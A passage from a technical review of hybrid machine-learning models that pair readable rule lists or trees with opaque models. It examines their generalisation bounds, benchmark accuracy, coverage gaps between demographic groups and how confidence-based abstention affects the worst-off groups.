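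Decision trees can do the same job as lists. A leaf can either answer or defer, which makes it easier to leave exceptions to the opaque model. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) learns a series of small trees. Each tree defers where the opaque model helps most, and later trees reduce the region that still needs it. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) compares similar trees with the lists of Frost and colleagues and finds no evidence of a difference in accuracy at equal coverage.

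### Sufficient explanations

Frost and colleagues also want the rules to give sufficient explanations. An explanation is sufficient if everyone who fits it gets the same decision. If a bank refuses one applicant for earning only 15,000 but lends to another who earns 10,000, its explanation was not sufficient. A separate router can cause this problem when two applicants match the same rule for refusal but the router sends one of them to the opaque part, which approves the loan.

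When the rules themselves do the routing, this can't happen, as long as the explanation includes the earlier rules that the person didn't match. In the heart-disease example, the full explanation for a "no disease" prediction is that the person matches the negative rule (over 40 with a certain type of chest pain) and no positive rule. Matching the negative rule isn't enough, because the person might also match a positive one. If every rule in a list gives the same label, such as refusing a loan, matching any one rule is enough, and the explanations are much shorter. A refused applicant then knows which condition has to change, although the changed application may go to the opaque part and be refused there.

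Frost and colleagues say that Wang and Lin's models have this property but that Hybrid Rule Sets, Companion Rule Lists and HybridCORELS lack it, because earlier methods typically use a separate router. This reason is convincing for Companion Rule Lists when users may switch to the opaque part for individual inputs. It is less convincing for HybridCORELS, whose finished lists have exactly the same form as those of Frost and colleagues.

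Unlike most guarantees for hybrid models, sufficiency holds for every input, not just on average. But it concerns consistency, not accuracy, so a rule can be sufficient and still be wrong about every member of some group.

### The generalisation bound for HybridCORELS

All of these methods fit rules to training data, and a system may do worse on new people. Ferry and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse. Their toy example is a square of 36 cells, each belonging to one of two classes. An opaque model can label every cell separately, so there are 2^36 possible models, or about 69 billion. A hybrid groups the middle 16 cells into four blocks that each get a single label, and labels the other 20 cells separately, so there are 2^24 possible hybrids, or about 17 million.

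With fewer possible models, less data is enough to rule out the bad ones. According to a standard result, if some model in a set H makes no errors, the probability that a learner picks a model with no errors on n training records but a true error above ε is at most |H|e^(−εn). To keep that probability below 5% for ε = 5%, about 560 records are enough for the 2^36 opaque models and about 390 for the 2^24 hybrids. This reduction depends on knowing in advance which region is simple.

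The theorem itself covers any hybrid with a finite number of possible parts. Let H_s be the set of possible interpretable parts, H_c the set of possible opaque parts and C the coverage. If the right region is known, the probability that the learned hybrid has a true error above ε is at most

(1 − |H_c|)Cⁿ + (1 − |H_s|)(1 − C)ⁿ + |H_c|((1 − C)e^(−ε) + C)ⁿ + |H_s|(Ce^(−ε) + 1 − C)ⁿ.

The last two terms usually matter most. A training record can reveal that the opaque part is bad only if the record falls outside the region, which happens with probability 1 − C. One record therefore fails to reveal a bad opaque part with probability at most (1 − C)e^(−ε) + C, and all n records must fail for it to go undetected. The last term is the corresponding bound for the interpretable part, which learns only from records inside the region. The first two terms account for samples in which one part gets no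 records.

The bound is tightest at intermediate coverage, because high coverage leaves too few records for the opaque part and low coverage leaves too few for the interpretable part. The next table gives the bound for 1,000 possible interpretable parts, a billion possible opaque parts, 1,000 training records and ε = 5%.

| Coverage | Largest possible probability that the error exceeds 5% |
|---|---|
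| 10% | no guarantee |
| 20% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 60% | no guarantee |

The best coverage falls as the opaque part becomes more complex, because that part then needs more of the data, and rises with the total number of records.

Ferry and colleagues call this best level a "sweet spot" and take it as a sign that a hybrid could be more accurate than the opaque part alone. The theorem doesn't support that inference. If an opaque model without errors also exists, the standard result limits the probability of failure for the opaque part alone to 10^9 × e^(−50), or about 2 in 10 trillion, which is far below the bound in every row of the table. The theorem's bound compares hybrids with one another. It also misses the saving in the toy example, because it counts every possible opaque part in full. Ferry and colleagues warn that the bound is loose and that practitioners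 have to find the best coverage by experiment.

The theorem also assumes that some hybrid makes no errors. That is false for data like COMPAS, where people with identical records have different outcomes. If the right region is unknown, as it normally is, the bound becomes a sum over all possible regions and is much weaker.

The proof bears on the worst case because it shows that each part probably has an error of at most ε on its own inputs. Where the assumptions hold, neither the people whom the rules cover nor the people whom they leave out can do much worse than the average. The proof gives no such guarantee for any other group.

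### The theorem of Frost and colleagues

Frost and colleagues compare their greedy algorithm with the best possible list. If there is a list with k rules, coverage c and mistake rate b, where b counts mistakes only among the records the list covers, their algorithm will find a list with at most 4k rules, coverage of at least c/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4b.

If some three-rule list covers 60% of people and is wrong about 5% of them, the algorithm finds a list of at most 12 rules that covers at least 30% of people and is wrong about at most 20% of them. If the best list is wrong about 25% or more of the people it covers, the theorem does not limit the error rate of the list the algorithm finds.

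These figures come from a more general statement with two adjustable numbers, α and β, where 0 < α < β < 1. The algorithm requires each rule to cover at least a share αc/k of the data and stops once coverage reaches (1 − β)c. The result has at most k/α rules, coverage of at least (1 − β)c and a mistake rate of at most b/(β − α). Setting α = 1/4 and β = 1/2 gives 4k, c/2 and 4b.

The proof compares the algorithm's list with the ideal list at each step. Until the algorithm stops, it has covered less than a share 1 − β of what the ideal list covers, so at least a share β remains. Some of the ideal list's rules may match too few of the remaining records for the algorithm to use them. There are at most k such rules, and each accounts for less than αc/k of the data, so together they account for at most αc. The ideal list's other rules must therefore cover at least (β − α)c.

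Even if all the ideal list's mistakes fall within that part, the average mistake rate there is at most b/(β − α). At least one usable rule does no worse than this average. The algorithm always picks the usable rule with the lowest mistake rate, so its choice also stays within that bound. This holds for every rule it picks, so the bound holds for the whole list.

The number of rules is limited because each rule covers at least αc/k and the algorithm stops once coverage reaches (1 − β)c. For α = 1/4 and β = 1/2, this argument gives a bound of 2k rules, which is tighter than the stated 4k. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the mistake rate is at most 1.25b, but coverage may drop to a tenth of the ideal.

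The rules may also be harder to read than those of the ideal list. The proof requires rules that don't overlap, so the second rule becomes "not the first condition, and the second", the third becomes "neither of the first two, and the third", and so on. The algorithm must therefore choose among combinations of up to k conditions. For k = 3, a list of three one-condition rules could become 12 rules with three conditions each. The search also gets slower, since 200 single conditions give about 1.3 million combinations of up to three.

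The theorem so far concerns training data. A further result gives the number of records needed to make the training figures reliable. For a three-rule list chosen from 300 candidates, with coverage of at least 50%, it takes about 720,000 records to be 95% sure that coverage and mistake rate are both within five percentage points of their true values. The COMPAS data have 6,150 records. Such formulas usually overestimate the number needed, but this one also assumes that new people come from the same population as the training data, so it does not protect against distribution shift.

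### Small groups

Both theorems limit errors averaged over many people. A list that covers 1,000 people and is wrong about 50 has a mistake rate of 5%, and those 50 could be every member of one small group. If the opaque part would have been right about 45 of them, the hybrid has lowered the group's accuracy from 90% to zero, and the list still meets the theorem's conditions. Similarly, the bound for HybridCORELS with ε = 5% allows the rules to be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 4% of the people they cover.

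The learning methods also make it hard to write rules for small groups. Pan and colleagues removed candidate rules that matched fewer than 5% of records in their experiments, and Ferry and colleagues removed those below 1%. The theorem of Frost and colleagues gives a minimum of 5% per rule when the ideal list has three rules and 60% coverage. These limits help avoid rules that fit a few records by accident. But a group that makes up 2% of the data and needs different treatment will either fall under rules written for a larger population or go to the opaque part. The outcome can vary by group, and Jabbar Zare and colleagues have measured such differences in coverage.

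HybridCORELS already rejects any rule list that covers too few people, and HybridCORELS-Post could in principle also reject any list that leaves a named group below some minimum accuracy. The algorithm would have to give up the shortcut of keeping only the most accurate ordering of each set of rules, because another ordering might be more accurate for that group. Even then, the minimum would hold only on the training data, which may have too few records from a small group to show how accurate the system will be for its other members.

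## Benchmark experiments on average accuracy

Researchers use experiments to find which coverage works best on real data, because the proofs don't show this. They train a hybrid on part of a dataset, test it on records set aside at random, and compare its average accuracy with that of the opaque part alone. Many hybrids roughly match the opaque part while giving interpretable answers for most inputs. A few seem to beat it. Such gains matter more to anyone hoping that the two parts will correct each other's errors, but there is little evidence for them.

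### HybridCORELS on three datasets

Ferry and colleagues tested HybridCORELS on the COMPAS records and on two larger sets of American census data. The task in Adult Income, which covers 48,842 people from 1994, is to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In ACS Employment, which covers 203,358 Texans from 2018, it is to predict who had a job. The opaque part was a random forest, AdaBoost or gradient boosting. The last two add small models one at a time, each trained to reduce the errors of the earlier ones.

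They split each dataset at random five times, using 60% of the records for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. They tried 12 levels of minimum coverage, from 10% to 97.5%. Because they chose the best hybrids on one set of records and measured them on another, lucky choices should not inflate the final curves.

On both census datasets, hybrids with about 70% coverage were as accurate as the opaque part alone, whichever ensemble they used. HybridCORELS matched or beat the two older methods, Hybrid Rule Sets and Companion Rule Lists, except that the version that learns its rules first fell behind on the employment data above 85% coverage.

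The differences between methods were small. In one set of examples from the employment data, Hybrid Rule Sets reached 72.8% accuracy with 64.3% coverage, while the other three methods reached 73.7% to 74.0% with 70% to 76% coverage. Ferry and colleagues picked these examples for their high test accuracy, so the figures slightly overstate the methods' accuracy.

Separate experiments measured the benefit of specialising the opaque part on the records that the rules do not cover. With AdaBoost, weighting these records 7.39 times as heavily as covered ones improved the opaque part's test accuracy in 93% of the experiments. The largest improvement at any setting was 2.27 percentage points, on the employment data with a minimum coverage of 95%. But at that coverage the opaque part handles about 5% of inputs, so this adds only about 0.1 points to the accuracy of the whole system.

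Ferry and colleagues also tried choosing rules for their own accuracy alone, ignoring the people left to the opaque part. They compared the two approaches on one split of the employment data, with the rules covering about 80% of people in both cases. The change raised the rules' accuracy only from about 74.1% to 74.5%, calculated from the published figures. The opaque part's accuracy on its own share fell from 71.9% to 60.4%, and the whole system's fell from 73.7% to 71.7%. The rules had left the opaque part with most of the people whose records were identical but whose outcomes differed. Some of these people would be hard for any model, so the opaque part's drop partly reflects a change in who was left over. Even in the better system, the accuracy of individual rules ranged from 60.0% to 84.8%.

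### Thirteen datasets and a built-in tolerance

Frost and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 13 yes-or-no tasks and ten random splits of each. They used the data to choose the opaque part, which was a boosted tree ensemble on five datasets, a support vector machine (which separates two classes with a boundary that may be curved) on four, a neural network on three and a single decision tree on one. The table gives their average test results and the standard deviation of the opaque part's accuracy across splits.

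| Task | Records | Opaque part alone | Standard deviation | Hybrid | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 270 | 82.1% | 4.1 | 81.9% | 12.4% |
| Radar signals | 351 | 94.6% | 2.2 | 94.8% | 17.5% |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 96.1% | 0.7 | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| Diabetes | 769 | 75.9% | 3.1 | 75.6% | 62.6% |
| Mammograms | 961 | 79.6% | 2.3 | 79.1% | 95.3% |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 99.8% | 0.3 | 99.8% | 54.1% |
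| Spam | 4,601 | 95.6% | 0.5 | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 6,907 | 66.8% | 1.2 | 66.6% | 99.9% |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 8,124 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 26.5% |
| Credit risk | 10,459 | 72.3% | 1.4 | 72.1% | 98.4% |
| Income | 32,561 | 84.0% | 0.4 | 83.5% | 89.6% |
| Bank marketing, version 1 | 41,188 | 89.9% | 0.2 | 89.8% | 99.1% |
| Bank marketing, version 2 | 41,188 | 91.7% | 0.2 | 91.1% | 66.6% |

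Coverage averaged 68.6%, with a median of 80.1%. Frost and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.2 percentage points, though the rounded figures in the table give 0.3. The largest loss, just over one point, was on spam, where the hybrid made 5.6 errors per hundred emails, over a quarter more than the 4.4 made by the opaque model alone.

The losses are small partly because the design limits the loss on the validation data to half a percentage point. If the validation data are reliable, the average loss should fall below that limit. The coverage figures are therefore more informative than the losses, because they show how many inputs the rules could take over within a loss limit fixed in advance.

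The same design makes gains unlikely, because the method keeps the longest acceptable list even if a shorter one was more accurate. The hybrid has a higher average only on the radar data, where the difference is 0.2 points and the opaque model's own accuracy varied by 2.2 points between splits.

On the COMPAS, credit and first bank datasets, the rules covered more than 98% of inputs, so the hybrid rarely used the opaque model and was close to a plain rule list. This supports Rudin's view that an interpretable model can often replace the opaque one on structured data. Some of the lists are long, however. The credit list averaged 28 rules, and in a list of that length, explaining an answer from the last rule means checking that the person matched none of the other 27.

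Low coverage can also come from the choice of rules. On the mushroom data, the list used one rule and covered 26.5% of cases, while a decision tree with 15 leaves covered every case and answered them all correctly. On the spam data, however, the list covered 90.6% and the tree 3.2%. Frost and colleagues judged their lists better than the trees on seven datasets and worse on four, but these comparisons mix accuracy, coverage and length.

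Chance strongly affects coverage in the smallest datasets. Half a percentage point of all 270 heart records is just over one patient, so a single validation error could determine where the list ended.

### Why rules get less accurate as they cover more

The greedy method of Frost and colleagues picks the most accurate rules first, so each later rule covers people who tend to be harder to classify. Rule accuracy therefore tends to fall as coverage grows, as their curves show on several datasets.

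The accuracy of the whole list falls more slowly than that of its newest rule. Suppose the first rules cover 60% of people and are correct for 95% of them, and another rule covers a further 20% and is correct for 80% of them. The whole list is then correct for 91.25% of the people it covers. A curve of overall rule accuracy would show a drop of less than four points, although accuracy is 15 points lower for people under the new rule than for those under the earlier ones.

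Whether the system loses accuracy depends on how well the opaque model would have done on the same people. If it would also have classified about 80% of that last group correctly, the new rule doesn't change accuracy, but if it would have classified about 90% correctly, the system loses two percentage points. So in the examples where rules reach high coverage without losing accuracy, either simple rules capture the pattern or no model can predict those cases well. COMPAS may be closer to the second kind, since even the selected neural network was right only two-thirds of the time.

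On data from a survey of young people and delinquency, Wang found that accuracy stayed almost flat up to about 70% coverage and then dropped quickly, as the remaining people needed more and more rules. Results on Adult Income fit the same pattern. Ferry and colleagues reached about 70% coverage without losing accuracy, while Frost and colleagues lost half a point at about 90%, though the two studies used different rules and different opaque models.

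### Hybrid Rule Sets and Companion Rule Lists

Wang measured the "free transparency" of Hybrid Rule Sets, the highest coverage they could reach without losing accuracy. On tabular data, the opaque models were a random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. Free transparency was 61% to 82% on the delinquency survey, 89% to 91% on credit-card defaults, 65% to 82% on reoffending, and only 10% to 26% on hospital readmission of diabetes patients. For a set of 1,000 Yelp reviews, the opaque model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes words in sequence. Lists of positive and negative words handled 43% of the reviews without losing accuracy.

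These figures are probably too high. Wang used a single split, with 80% of the records for training, and identified the highest free coverage from test results. Among many candidate models, some will match the opaque part's accuracy by luck, and selecting on test results favours them. The Yelp test set had only 200 reviews, so the opaque part's measured accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about three percentage points, and a real loss of one or two points could easily go unnoticed.

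The delinquency hybrid also shows that a readable part can match an opaque one's accuracy without being as useful. With XGBoost as the opaque part, a single rule covered 78% of the young people and predicted no delinquency for all of them, so every error it made was a missed case. If a school or court wants to detect delinquency, overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether this rule is an acceptable substitute for XGBoost.

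Wang's second experiment, on medical crowdfunding, gave a less favourable result. The data covered 51,228 appeals, and the task was to predict which would raise less than 10% of their target. A neural network that used a week of daily activity was 96% accurate. A hybrid whose seven rules covered 82% of appeals was only 77% accurate. If the network remained 96% accurate on the other 18%, the rules were about 73% accurate on the appeals they covered.

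This comparison is a little unfair to the rules, because Wang allowed them to use only information available at launch. This meant they could give an early warning, which the network could not. Still, the loss of 19 points shows that coverage may greatly reduce accuracy when the opaque part has much better information. A reader can also spot that one printed rule predicts failure for any appeal launched before the 18th of the month. That looks more like an accident of the data than a sensible basis for prediction, although a person would have to check.

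Pan and colleagues tested Companion Rule Lists on eight datasets of 1,000 to 80,755 records each. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. They compared the lists with those from CORELS and Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists, two methods that are trained without information about the opaque model's errors. The score was, in effect, accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage.

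With a random forest as the opaque part, Companion Rule Lists scored highest on seven of the eight datasets, beating the better of the two rivals by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. Pan and colleagues had tuned both rivals on the test data, which should have helped them, although they tuned for the accuracy of the list on its own. The result is decent evidence that rules work better in a hybrid when the algorithm takes the opaque part into account. It compares one hybrid with another, so it doesn't show that a hybrid is more accurate than its own opaque part.

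Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people, mostly students, to choose between a rule and an opaque model after seeing the estimated accuracy of each. About 80% accepted a rule when the relative loss of accuracy was 4% or less. At 5%, the share fell by about another 20 points, but at least 30% still chose the rule when the loss reached 25%. Such users would accept most of the average losses in these benchmarks. Individual rules can be much worse than the average, though. The fourth rule in the delinquency example had a relative loss of 27%.

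### Whether the COMPAS gain is real

The best evidence that a hybrid can beat both of its parts comes from Ferry and colleagues' COMPAS experiments. When they learned the rules first, average accuracy was highest at intermediate coverage, higher than for either the opaque part alone or hybrids that left almost everything to the rules. One example is the three-rule system with 68.1% accuracy and 42.7% coverage. Ferry and colleagues say it does better on new data than the forest alone, but they show the comparison in a plot and don't report the gain as a number.

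A test set of one-fifth of the COMPAS data contains 1,230 people, so a measured accuracy of 68.1% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, because only the people for whom exactly one model is right affect the difference. If that happens for 10% of people, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points. A gain would then have to be nearly two points to be distinguishable from chance on a single split.

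Averaging over five splits reduces the noise, but by less than five separate datasets would, because all five splits draw on the same 6,150 records. Frost and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.2 points on their version of COMPAS, which indicates roughly how large the noise might be. That figure can't establish whether the gain is noise, because an easy test set raises the accuracy of both models. The gains on each of the five splits would be a better test than the spread of each model's accuracy.

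Some details suggest that the gain is real. The peak appeared consistently with all three kinds of opaque part, and also when Ferry and colleagues chose the rules without regard to the people those rules did not cover. They attribute the peak to regularisation, meaning that simple rules stop the system from fitting noise in the training data. This is plausible for a small dataset in which people with the same record often have different outcomes.

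The gain came mainly from methods that learn the rules first, and those that train the opaque part first didn't show the same trend. Accuracy was equal on the two larger datasets. Frost and colleagues found no gain on COMPAS either, though their method wasn't designed to find one. A small real gain over tree ensembles on this dataset seems more likely than not, but it is too uncertain to show that hybrids are generally more accurate than their parts.

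### Linear models and images

Other hybrids replace the rules with linear models. In Wang and Lin's version, the linear model answers when its score is clearly high or low and passes the cases in between to the opaque model. They tested it alongside their rule-based version on tabular and text data, and report an efficient trade-off between coverage and accuracy. *Transparency Promotion with Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors* (Rafique et al., 2020) extends the idea to tasks with several possible answers by giving each answer its own linear model.

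*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned router to send each input to one of several small models. The design can also include a neural network for inputs that the small models don't handle. If the router is a neural network, a person can read the chosen model but can't see why the router chose it. Frost and colleagues say that neither this design nor the linear competitors guarantee sufficient explanations.

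Images are harder, since a rule about individual pixels would mean little to a reader. *Route, Interpret, Repeat* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) starts from a trained neural network and uses it to detect features that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing. It then fits small logical models to these features, each covering a share of the images, and leaves the other images to a neural network. People can read the logic but can't see how the network detects the features, so a readable rule can still give the wrong answer if the network mistakes a brown wing for a black one.

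### What equal averages leave open

Several of the rule-based experiments use the same datasets. Ferry et al., Frost et al. and Pan et al. all use Adult Income, and COMPAS, the delinquency survey and another set of reoffending records are each used twice. Most of the data are tables with at most about a hundred columns, and most of the opaque models are tree ensembles. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how these methods would perform on a bank's credit records, but a weak guide to tasks where large neural networks have a big advantage.

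Random splits also make the test records resemble the training records. The COMPAS test set comes from the same county and years as the training set, and the employment test set comes from the same state and year. The results therefore do not measure accuracy in other places or later years.

Even within the same population, equal average accuracy is compatible with very different effects on individuals. In Pan and colleagues' delinquency example, the first rule covers 83.7% of the young people, and the rule and the opaque part each classify 93.3% of that group correctly. The two might give identical answers, in which case adding the rule changes nothing. Or they might err on entirely different people, in which case the rule would change the answer for 13.4% of those it covers, correcting an error in half of these cases and introducing one in the other half. Average accuracy would be the same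 in both scenarios, but in the second, most of the new errors could fall on one small group.

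## Who is routed where: audits by group

In the COMPAS example, the rules cover many people over 30 and nobody under 24. In a May 2026 audit, Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured how common such differences are in four methods (Hybrid Rule Sets, Companion Rule Lists and the two versions of HybridCORELS), using the COMPAS, Adult Income and ACS Employment data. They looked at who gets a readable decision rather than how accurate the decisions are. Most evidence on accuracy by group comes from non-hybrid models.

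### The coverage gap

The coverage gap, which Jabbar Zare and colleagues call interpretability coverage disparity, is the difference in coverage between the best-covered group and the worst-covered one:

gap = max C_p − min C_p, where C_p is the coverage of group p.

If the rules cover 240 of 600 men and 320 of 400 women, coverage is 40% for men and 80% for women, a gap of 40 percentage points. The overall coverage of 56% doesn't show this difference.

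A single model could have a large gap by chance, so Jabbar Zare and colleagues audited many models of nearly equal accuracy. They chose ten settings per method to produce different levels of coverage. For each setting, they trained one model on the original training data and 1,000 more on random resamples of it, for a total of 10,010 models per method. They removed duplicates, sorted the rest into four bins by coverage, and kept only models whose training accuracy was within 1% of the bin's reference model (at least 69.3% if the reference was 70% accurate). They then measured gaps by age, gender and race on records held back from training.

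Coverage differed substantially between groups in nearly every setting. Several gaps approached 1.0, meaning the rules covered almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. On COMPAS, Hybrid Rule Sets generally gave African-American defendants lower coverage than the other racial groups, even among models with similar overall coverage. The audit doesn't establish why the gaps occur, but Jabbar Zare and colleagues suspect correlations among features, outcomes and group membership that vary by dataset.

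The gaps were usually largest when overall coverage was between 25% and 75%. The gap's rise and fall with coverage was statistically significant in six to eight of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute, depending on the method. This pattern is partly arithmetic. With two groups of equal size and 10% overall coverage, the gap can't exceed 0.20 even if every covered person belongs to the same group, while at 50% coverage it can reach 1. The middle range still matters because that is where a hybrid makes substantial use of both its parts, and it includes the 70% coverage that Ferry and colleagues reached without losing average accuracy.

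### Arbitrary routing

The audit also asked whether the same person would get a readable decision from one model and an opaque one from another that is just as accurate. If f is the share of these models whose rules cover the person, then

arbitrariness = 1 − 2|f − ½|.

If the rules cover a defendant in 100 of 200 equally accurate models, the defendant's score is 1, the maximum. If they cover the defendant in 180, f is 0.9 and the score is 0.2. If they cover the defendant in all 200, the score is 0.

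For all four methods, scores were low when one part answered nearly everyone and much higher at moderate coverage. So whether a defendant could read the grounds for a decision sometimes depended on which random resample the designer trained on. The scores probably overstate this a little, because each bin spans a range of coverage. A model that covers 26% of people and one that covers 49% must route at least 23% of people differently, so part of their disagreement comes from the gap in coverage rather than from chance.

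### Capping the gap

Jabbar Zare and colleagues then added a cap on the gap to both versions of HybridCORELS. When the search finds a rule list that would become the best so far, it records the list only if the gap on the training data doesn't exceed the cap, which was 0.05 in most experiments. This works like the existing minimum on overall coverage. Reordering a set of rules doesn't change whom they cover, so the algorithm can still store only the best ordering.

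The cap also made gaps smaller and less variable on the test records of all three datasets. Accuracy fell slightly in some settings and rose slightly in others, and the lists needed few extra rules. On COMPAS, even a cap of 0.01 on the gender gap caused no substantial loss of average accuracy. Arbitrariness hardly changed, which makes sense because a cap on group totals doesn't determine which individuals are chosen.

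The cap often reduced differences in predictions between groups too. One measure is the equal-opportunity gap, which on COMPAS is the difference between groups in the share of reoffenders the model flags. If it flags 70% of the men who reoffend and 45% of the women who do, the gap is 0.25. Among the HybridCORELS-Post models with the highest coverage, tightening the cap on the gender coverage gap from 0.25 to 0.05 lowered the average equal-opportunity gap from about 0.25 to about 0.18. This was one of the larger reductions. Across all levels of coverage the effect was modest, and some settings showed little or none. The gap can also shrink because the model gets worse for the better-served group, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was better off.

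### Why a coverage gap is not an accuracy gap

A group's accuracy depends on its coverage and on how accurate each part is for its members:

group accuracy = coverage × accuracy of the rules + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of the opaque part.

A gap in coverage between groups can exist without a gap in accuracy, and vice versa. Suppose the rules cover 90% of group A and 30% of group B, and the rules and the opaque model are each right on 70% of the cases they answer in either group. The coverage gap is then 60 points and the accuracy gap is zero. If the rules instead cover half of each group, and both are right on 85% of the cases they answer in A and 65% in B, the coverage gap is zero and the accuracy gap is 20 points.

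Closing a coverage gap can lower worst-group accuracy. If the rules are right for 65% of the people they cover in group B, and the forest is right for 75% of the rest, B's accuracy is 72% when the rules cover 30% of the group. If coverage rises to 80% and those rates stay the same, B's accuracy falls to 67%. If B is a tenth of the population, this drop lowers average accuracy by half a point, which would be easy to miss. Jabbar Zare and colleagues report average accuracy but not accuracy by group, so their results don't show whether this happened.

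### Confident mistakes in the worst group

Some hybrids, such as Wang and Lin's linear version, route by confidence. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines how relying on confidence affects different groups. In selective classification, a model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average.

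The tests used neural networks on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes along with the right answer. Each group was a combination of answer and cue, and accuracy was typically lowest in groups where the cue pointed to the wrong answer.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy on the worst group's answered inputs as the model abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Falls |
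| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background of the photograph | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate logically | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, when the network answered only half of the inputs, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, but accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. The X-ray dataset has the clearest practical implications. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet. Jones and colleagues selected the training X-rays so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them, which makes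 the cue stronger than in the full collection.

They also compared each network with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them randomly across the groups. The real networks did substantially worse on the worst group. A second measure of confidence gave similar results.

Their explanation uses the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no task,

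confidence = ½ log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability the model gives its own answer. A confidence of 0 means p = 50%, and a confidence of 1 means p = 88%. With a threshold of τ, the model is right on inputs with margins of at least τ, wrong on those with margins of −τ or less, and abstains in between.

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes the normal, raising the threshold improves accuracy if the model is right at least half the time when it answers everything, and lowers accuracy otherwise. CelebA fits the second case because its worst-group accuracy starts below 50%.

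For example, let margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centred on 1 in group A and on −0.25 in group B. With a threshold of 1:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model answers everyone | 84.1% | 40.1% |
| Share answered at the threshold | 52.3% | 33.2% |
| Accuracy among those answered | 95.6% | 31.8% |
| Share of the whole group answered wrongly | 2.3% | 22.7% |

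If group B is 5% of the population, average accuracy among those answered rises from 81.9% to 93.6% while B's falls.

A hybrid passes the unanswered inputs to an opaque model, so the last row matters most for it. Those 22.7% of group B never reach the opaque model, so even a perfect one could raise B's accuracy only to 77.3%. If the opaque model is right for 70% of group B whatever the first model's confidence, the hybrid is right for about 57%, compared with 40% for the first model alone and 70% for the opaque model alone. Jones and colleagues studied abstention and didn't measure the accuracy of hybrids. Their proof also doesn't carry over directly to rule lists, which don't route by confidence.

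### Later work on deferral and fairness

Another risk is that the model abstains too often on small groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes unequal results to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that most methods for fair abstention compare only broad groups and overlook the subgroups within them. It proposes deciding cases from a small subgroup using evidence from the larger groups that contain it, and abstaining only where the data rule out every consistent answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) raises the possibility of deliberate abuse, in which an institution cites uncertainty as a pretext for deferring people it would rather not serve.

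Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, tackle confident mistakes more directly, with a router that is partly readable. It works in three steps:

1. It looks for rules that link group membership to predictions. If a model predicts low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and 40% of other people with one, the difference of 50 points marks a subgroup at risk.
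2. For a person in such a subgroup, it compares outcomes among the most similar people inside and outside a favoured reference group, such as white men. A large difference counts as a sign of unfair treatment.
3. It keeps predictions that look fair and confident. It passes predictions to a human reviewer if they look fair but unsure, or unfair but confident. It reverses those that look both unfair and unsure.

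According to Lenders and colleagues, this reduces differences between groups in error rates and in rates of favourable decisions, among the people for whom the system still makes a prediction. Passing on confident predictions that look unfair is useful for a hybrid because a confidence threshold would never catch them. Reversing predictions is more questionable because it assumes that an unsure prediction that looks unfair is probably wrong.

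### Training for the worst group

Another approach is to fix the model before adding any router. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a numerical penalty for errors. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise, over models, the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g.

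Suppose one model has a loss of 0.2 on 95% of people and 1.0 on the other 5%, and a second model has losses of 0.4 and 0.5 on the same two groups. Ordinary training favors the first model because its average loss is lower (0.24 against 0.405), while group training favors the second because its worst group loss is lower (0.5 against 1.0).

Group training can greatly improve worst-group accuracy on images. *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparison on Waterbirds in which worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group training, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 91.8%.

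Jones and colleagues also applied confidence thresholds to networks trained this way. Worst-group accuracy now rose as the networks abstained more, at close to the rate of the random comparison, though small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. This suggests that designers of confidence-routed hybrids should first make the answering model about equally accurate across groups. But group training needs group labels for the training data, which designers don't always have. It also works by gradually adjusting a model's weights, so it doesn't transfer easily to rule lists or trees.

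### Tree models on tabular data

Group training seems to offer much less on the tabular data that most rule-based hybrids use. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, including COMPAS and Adult Income. They tried more than 340,000 configurations and divided each dataset into four groups by two attributes, usually race and sex.

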